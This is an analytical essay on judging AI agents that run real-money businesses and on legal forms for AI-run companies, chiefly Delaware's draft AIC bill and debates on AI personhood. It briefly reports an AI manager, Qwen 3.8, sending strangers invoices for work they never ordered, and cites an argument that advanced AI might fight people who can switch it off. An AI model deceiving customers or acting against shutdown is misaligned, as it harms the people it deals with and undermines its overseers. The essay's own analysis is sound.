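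The price has some use, since it is roughly what somebody would have to pay to replace the helpers. But the effect on the outcome matters for judging the AI, and it is the hardest to know. In a real test nobody could be sure that the loss would have been $300,000, because the AI might have noticed the poor early sales and cancelled half the order. If the order had come in the second month, though, when the business had only $250,000, the business could have gone bankrupt and missed all its later earnings.

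Maria also can't add the effects up. If the factory would not have supplied the shop without her guarantee, and the AI couldn't have found another one, the guarantee was worth the whole $900,000 profit. Adding $300,000 for the refusal would make her help worth more than the profit itself.

She can still improve her guesses. Before refusing an order, she can write down how much she expects it to lose, then track how the product sells in other shops. For orders small enough to risk, she could toss a coin to decide whether her refusal stands. After fifty such orders, she would have a fair idea of how much her refusals were helping the business, if at all.

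### Comparing the AI with a control

An organiser can avoid putting a value on each intervention by running the business again with the same people and a worse manager. The AI's contribution is then a subtraction:

AI's contribution = profit of the AI with its human proxies − profit of the control with the same proxies

The control could be a weaker model or a fixed script. A script for Maria's shop might buy the ten best-selling kitchen gadgets, add 40% to the price and reorder each one when fewer than 20 are left. If this script made $850,000 with the same capital, guarantee and staff, her AI would have added only $50,000. The people, the money or a good year for kitchen gadgets would explain the rest. If the script lost the whole $100,000, the AI would account for most of her shop's result, even though it needed Maria to refuse one order.

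Vending-Bench already allows models to be compared without human help. Grok 4.3 started with $500 and finished with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 reached $10,537. Nobody helped either model, so apart from luck, nearly all of the difference comes from the models. Grok 4.3's loss also shows that not every manager makes money in the simulation.

Make Me a Million-Bench has an even simpler control, which is to do nothing. A business that spent nothing would have kept its $1,000 and ended with more money than any of the 15 that the three models ran for 77 hours. According to Faisal, Andon Labs said GPT-6.2 Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data. Profit alone is a harsh standard for such a short test, since most human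 founders would also have lost money by the fourth day.

Real proxies complicate the comparison because they don't treat two managers alike. If the control is a weak model that keeps proposing terrible orders, Maria will refuse more of its orders than of the better AI's. Her refusals will raise the control's profit and make the better AI look less impressive than it is. The organiser should therefore give the staff the same written rules for both models and, as far as possible, hide which one they are dealing with. The organiser could also run the better AI again with a proxy who only handles formalities. The difference between its two results would be an estimate of how much the human's judgement contributed.

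### Why one run can't settle it

Luck can easily outweigh the differences a test is meant to measure. Andon Labs' published results for Make Me a Million-Bench vary widely between businesses run by the same model. Claude's five businesses lost between $95 and $503, and Gemini's five lost between $130 and $311. Claude lost less on average, $203 against $256, but Gemini lost less in seven of the 25 possible pairings of one business from each model. If Andon Labs had run only one business per model, it would have had a 28% chance of reversing the ranking.

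Scores vary even between simulated runs. On the September leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094) over five runs and the older Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (± $1,181). The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better at running a vending machine.

Repeating the test is expensive at Suleyman's scale. Suppose Maria's AI really does earn $250,000 more profit than the control on average, but luck makes the profit of each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $300,000. By the standard formula, she would need about 23 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That means 46 businesses and, at $100,000 each, $4.6 million of starting capital. Few organisers can afford this, which is a good reason to run many small tests or simulations first, although a shop with $1,000 poses different problems from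 one with $100,000.

The runs also wouldn't be identical. All 46 shops would compete for the same customers if they opened at once, and opening them one after another would mean that some traded over Christmas and others in February.

One success proves still less when many people have tried. If a reckless strategy has a 2% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and 100 organisers each try it once, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. We would probably hear about the success and not the failures. Manifold's $10,000 question addresses this by ruling out activities, such as gambling, where somebody could deploy many agents and let a few win at random. The rule is sensible, but it won't exclude every lucky winner, because choosing a novelty product for an online shop also depends partly on luck.

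### What a report should disclose

Hardly anyone will run 46 shops, but every organiser can publish what people did. Most of the information is already in the organiser's bank statements, emails and software logs, and a Delaware draft bill would require AI-run companies to keep logs anyway. At a minimum, a report on a real-money test should state:

- who legally owned the business and held its accounts, who else could log in or move money, what spending limits applied, and which payments a person or a bank held up
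- what people had decided before the start, such as the premises, the product or the suppliers, and how many trial runs they used to improve the instructions
- the AI's full instructions, with the date of every later change
- the orders the AI submitted, next to the orders the business actually placed
- for each intervention, who did it, which of the five kinds of help it was, whether the AI had asked for it, how long it took, and what would probably have happened otherwise
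- every refusal, with the amount at stake and the reason the person wrote down at the time
- the market price of all help that the business got free or cheaply, including guarantees, volunteers' work and computing
- how much of the revenue came from people who knew that they were buying from an experiment
- how many runs the organisers started, including any they abandoned, with the result of each one and of any control

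## Would a new kind of legal entity remove the human?

The organiser of a real-money test would still need a human proxy under either of two proposals to change who owns a business that an AI runs. The first would leave the company with no owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already allows this. The second is a bill drafted by Delaware officials for a company managed by an AI and owned by a person or another company. The bill would change what the proxy does and how much of it goes on record.

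### A company that nobody owns

Suppose Maria, the researcher with an AI-run shop, follows Bayern's method. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, which requires the company to do whatever the AI decides. She then puts in the starting capital and resigns. The LLC can still own property and make contracts, but nobody owns it or can overrule the software. The AI gets most of the practical benefits of legal personality without any legislature voting to grant them.

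The argument depends on what happens when an LLC's last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model statute that many states have adopted, the company dissolves after 90 days without a member. But the Act lets an operating agreement change most of its rules, and Bayern read the 90-day rule as one that can be changed. He also had a fallback, in which Maria forms two LLCs that own each other and then leaves both.

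Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). A court might well reject it too. Legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses with owners, and a judge would be reluctant to find that a legislature had created independent software companies by omitting a clause from a list. Delaware's LLC law is harder to read this way, because a company without members has to wind up unless somebody becomes a new member.

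Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern was right and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest helps most. He doubted that governments could stop these companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, a company can move to another state if one becomes strict, and states compete for registration fees. The first of these reasons has become stronger since the Treasury stopped collecting the names of American companies' owners.

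Daniel Gervais and John Nay took a more hopeful view in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in the journal *Science*. They also thought that the laws of several states did not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge. But they wanted lawmakers to use the company form to control AI, because a registered company gives injured people something to sue.

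An ownerless LLC would be almost useless for a real-money test, because a bank must identify an individual who controls the company and the tax application also requires one. Maria would have to resign as a member and then return as the person in control. If she truthfully told the bank that nobody controlled the company, it wouldn't open the account. An ownerless company could avoid banks by using only crypto, but that would be less practical for a shop that has to pay rent than for the criminals LoPucki describes.

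### What the Delaware draft would create

Nay now runs Norm Ai, which makes AI for legal and compliance work, and has helped bring his idea to Delaware. In July 2025, state officials announced a joint resolution in favour of an AI sandbox, a programme in which regulators let selected firms try something new under supervision and waive some of the usual rules. Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) noted that the sandbox would still need legislation. According to Government Technology, the state's AI commission chose to explore corporate governance first because so many companies are incorporated in Delaware.

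The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC has exactly one member, which owns it, and a manager, which must be an AI agent. The member signs the formation papers under penalty of perjury, puts in the starting cash and picks the AI, which then runs the business. If the AIC loses its manager, for instance because the laboratory withdraws the model, the member must appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime.

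The AIC would be the legal person, and its member would own it and receive the profits. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes this as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, which is misleading if it suggests that the AI owns the entity. The draft counts the AI as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager, and the operating agreement binds the AI. But the AI gets no property or pay, so it has nothing to lose by breaking the agreement.

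Under the draft's chapter on the sandbox, only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Maria would therefore need a Delaware LLC of her own to own the AIC. Press accounts say that the member can be a person or an entity, which is true of the draft's chapter on AICs, but the sandbox chapter overrides it. One AIC can't own another, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's two companies that own each other. The application must also name an individual as the contact with the state, and anyone who delivers legal papers must be able to reach a human representative of the member.

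The draft also covers what a company "knows" when only its software has read the emails, a question that the United Nations' model law on automated contracts left open. An AIC and its AI are presumed to know any fact that the AI holds or can derive from its training. If the AI has read a warning that a batch of chargers catches fire, the company is presumed to know about the danger. The rule may go too far, because a large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text. For example, an AIC would probably be presumed to know about the ban on onion futures, even though a colleague had to point it out to Claudius.

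### When the owner has to pay

The member's liability is the part of the draft that is most disputed and matters most to someone who wants to run a test. An LLC's owner is already shielded from most of the company's debts. An AIC's member would get some extra protection and take on some extra duties. In the table, the member is Maria's LLC, and the AIC exists to sell lamps.

| What happens | What the member risks |
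|---|---|
| The AI buys unsellable stock and the AIC runs short of money | Its investment, and further payments to keep the AIC adequately capitalised |
| Someone sues the member only because the AI was acting on its behalf | Nothing, if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time |
| The member uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law | Liability, however much capital the AIC has |
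| The AIC starts trading onion futures | Liability, if the member allowed it and knew or should have known that this was outside the AIC's stated purpose |
| The member's own careless conduct injures somebody | Whatever liability other law imposes |

To count as "adequately capitalised", the AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for what it does and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or in very safe short-term securities.

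The draft leaves the minimum open, so suppose it is $50,000. Maria's AIC starts with $100,000 in cash, and its AI spends $60,000 on lamps. The company still has $100,000 in assets, but only $40,000 of that is cash, so the member has to add $10,000. In effect, the AI could use only half of the starting capital. Maria would have to put in $150,000 for the AI to have the full $100,000 of Suleyman's test to spend.

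Suppose one of the lamps burns down a warehouse and a court orders the AIC to pay $2 million. If the AIC had $100,000 in assets, it would need over $1.95 million more to be adequately capitalised again. The draft requires the member to make whatever contributions are necessary, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Read literally, that makes the member pay nearly all the damages, which the owner of an ordinary LLC would not normally have to do. But another section states that the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Perhaps the drafters meant the contributions to cover ordinary trading losses and not disasters. A court would have to decide which reading is right, and a lawyer advising Maria would need to form a view before she applied.

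The member can also take profits out of an AIC, as long as enough capital remains afterwards. If a court decided that the duty to top up didn't cover the fire, the AIC might have little more than its minimum capital to pay the owner of the burnt warehouse, because the member had taken the profits months earlier.

Even the literal reading doesn't guarantee that the victim gets paid. The member is a company, and Maria isn't normally liable for its debts. It has to prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to stay that way. If it goes bankrupt, it stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must dissolve.

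### What would change in a real-money test

Maria's role would be narrower than that of most human proxies so far. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". Anthropic required a human to check each of Claudius's purchases, which would probably not fit this definition. Andon Labs' approval of large purchases might not fit it either. The AI would also have legal authority to manage the company, whereas the member wouldn't be the company's agent merely by owning it.

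But the member still has some real business work, because only the member can bring a lawsuit in the AIC's name. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the AIC as able to sue at the agent's direction, which doesn't match the legal text. If a factory sent faulty lamps, the AI could demand a refund, but Maria would decide whether to take the factory to court, which could easily be the most valuable decision of the year.

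The member can also change the AI's "structure, abilities, and training" during the test, and has to amend the operating agreement only if the change makes the agreement's summary of the AI incorrect. If the AI lost money for three months, Maria could legally retrain it to discount less. If she replaced it, she might have to run the shop for up to 30 days first. When she published her results, she would have to say which model made the profit and in which months.

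The record-keeping rules might be the draft's most useful contribution to testing. The AI and the member must each keep a signed record of every action they take. Organisers would have to keep these records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox and show them to the state on request. A reader could compare the two logs to count the interventions and see what each one changed. Andon Labs and Anthropic have not published records as complete as these.

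But the public might never see the logs. The Delaware General Assembly draft exempts whatever the organisers submit to the state from freedom-of-information requests, as Quinn (2026) also notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Organisers could publish their own logs, and the ones with good results probably would. The draft requires a final public report on the whole programme but doesn't specify how much of each test the report must cover.

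Maria would still need to open a bank account. An AIC can't go into banking, but the draft's definition of cash includes money on deposit, which implies that an AIC will have an account. The sandbox can waive Delaware's rules, but not the federal rules on identifying the people behind a company. The draft also requires an AIC to have "AIC" in its name, which might make a bank wary, since several large banks don't let outside agents move money at all.

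Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and when it will end, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and how to complain. This would largely solve the problem Hadfield raised, that people can't find the human behind an AI agent. It would also change the test, because a wholesaler who learns that the customer is a temporary experiment with a liability shield may insist on payment in advance, while a company that wants publicity may offer better terms than it would give an ordinary shop. Either reaction would affect the profit for reasons unrelated to the AI's skill.

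A stranger, less noticed restriction is that the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, so it excludes individuals. On a strict reading, an AIC could sell lamps to a hotel but not to someone furnishing a flat. Luna's boutique couldn't operate as an AIC on those terms, and neither could the online retail business Suleyman had in mind, unless the AI sold to other companies. The drafters may not have meant this, since the same chapter keeps consumer protection law in force and invites complaints about consumer matters. If they did, the restriction would protect the public well but rule out most of the tests people have run.

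An organiser of a small test would be better off with an ordinary LLC. Each test in the sandbox can last up to 24 months, which is long enough for a business that is supposed to make $1 million in a few months. But the sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, so only organisers admitted in the first six months could use the full period. The committee would have 30 days to decide on an application and could take another 30. There is also a tax of $1,000 a year, as much as the entire starting capital of each business in *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

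### Congress and the critics

Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn described it as still a draft. The legislature will probably receive it next year, according to Spotlight Delaware reporting cited in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it includes a tax.

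The first reactions ranged from interest to ridicule. Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that a sandbox would let the state test how autonomous AI businesses operate. *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on a corporate-law blog, suggested that people might look back on the plan as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark".

On 26 October, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The title of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

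Comer's question about the industry is fair. Norm Ai leads the partnership through which companies help to develop the AIC framework, and Nay wrote the Fortune article supporting the framework with Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. She would chair the committee that admits companies, and courts couldn't review its decisions under the state's administrative procedure law. Delaware also has money at stake, since corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. TechSpot reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the formation fees AICs could generate. LoPucki's warning about states competing for companies seems relevant.

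Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough. Supporters can reply that shareholders of ordinary companies have a similar shield, and that the AIC's member has duties that most shareholders don't. That is a good reply for debts to suppliers, because a supplier can read the disclosure, ask for a guarantee or refuse to deal.

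It is less convincing when the company does something wrong. If a salesman at an ordinary company cheats customers, the company has to compensate them, but the salesman is also personally liable and may go to prison. Limited liability has always relied partly on people inside the company fearing such consequences. In an AIC, the AI takes the salesman's place, and no court can punish it. If an AIC's manager sent strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, as Qwen 3.8 did, and its member didn't know, it's doubtful that the member would have "used" the AIC for fraud. The victims might then have a claim only against the company.

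Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning autonomous companies would drive them offshore, out of reach of any court. Some people would certainly go, but anyone trying to avoid the courts is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes Delaware's attorney general and chief justice. Honest organisers can already use an LLC, as ClawBank did for its agent Manfred, without holding a minimum amount of cash or keeping a log for the state. The sandbox would add useful supervision, but only of people willing to accept it, and they are not the ones who most need it.

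### States that rule out AI personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment.

Laws that deny AI personhood wouldn't necessarily stop an AIC from trading. Idaho could refuse to recognise the AI as a person and still recognise the company, just as it recognises a company whose stock system reorders cola automatically. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar an AI from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Manfred's LLC is registered in Ohio, so the bill might force the LLC's human owner to become its manager on paper, but that wouldn't reveal whether the owner or Manfred was making the decisions.

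Pope Leo XIV raised a more basic objection on 30 October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. This is a serious worry in commerce, because the people who choose a model, write its instructions and take its profits could blame the AI when somebody gets hurt. Air Canada tried roughly this with its chatbot, and its argument would have been much stronger if the chatbot had been a legal person with $500 in assets.

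The objection applies less directly to the AIC, because the draft keeps a named member with duties. But a human signature isn't enough if the member can avoid paying by knowing as little as possible.

### The case for limited personhood

A company has no mind or conscience either, but the law treats it as a person because this is convenient for everyone who deals with it. This status doesn't imply that a company has feelings or should vote. An AI could have a similarly limited status that let it own a fund, make contracts and be held liable for up to the fund's value. A supplier who can see that the fund contains $100,000 may be safer than one who has to look for a human principal, who could be abroad or penniless.

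Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, make a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An advanced AI may have goals that differ from ours, and without rights it has little reason to cooperate with people, who can switch it off or take whatever it produces. If it could make enforceable contracts and keep what it earned, it would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. A court could also punish the AI by taking its money when there is no human salesman to punish.

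The argument depends on the AI trying to keep its money. Claudius's instructions included a warning about bankruptcy, but it still ran its first shop at a loss, so a fine might not have changed its behaviour much. Newer models manage money better, but making money in a test doesn't show that the threat of losing it would deter them. A model can also run as thousands of copies, and a fine on one might not deter the others. Salib and Goldstein's case is mainly about future systems with more stable goals, and it could be right about those without justifying personhood for the software that runs a shop today.

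Limited personhood would have one clear benefit for testing. If the AI owned the starting capital and only the AI was liable, nobody would have to veto its purchases to protect their own savings. The organiser could let it succeed or go bankrupt, and the result would be attributable to the AI far more than in the tests so far. But because only the AI would be liable, the owner of the burnt warehouse could claim only against its $100,000.

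Compulsory insurance would be a better way to get both. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it. If it did, an insurer would pay for the fire, and the premium would appear in the business's accounts as a cost the AI had to cover. The insurer would set conditions, such as a ban on selling electrical goods without a safety certificate, but it could publish them in advance, which would interfere with the test much less than an anxious owner reading every order.

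Even if state law made an AI a legal person, the AI would still need a human to get a bank account, because states cannot change federal banking rules.
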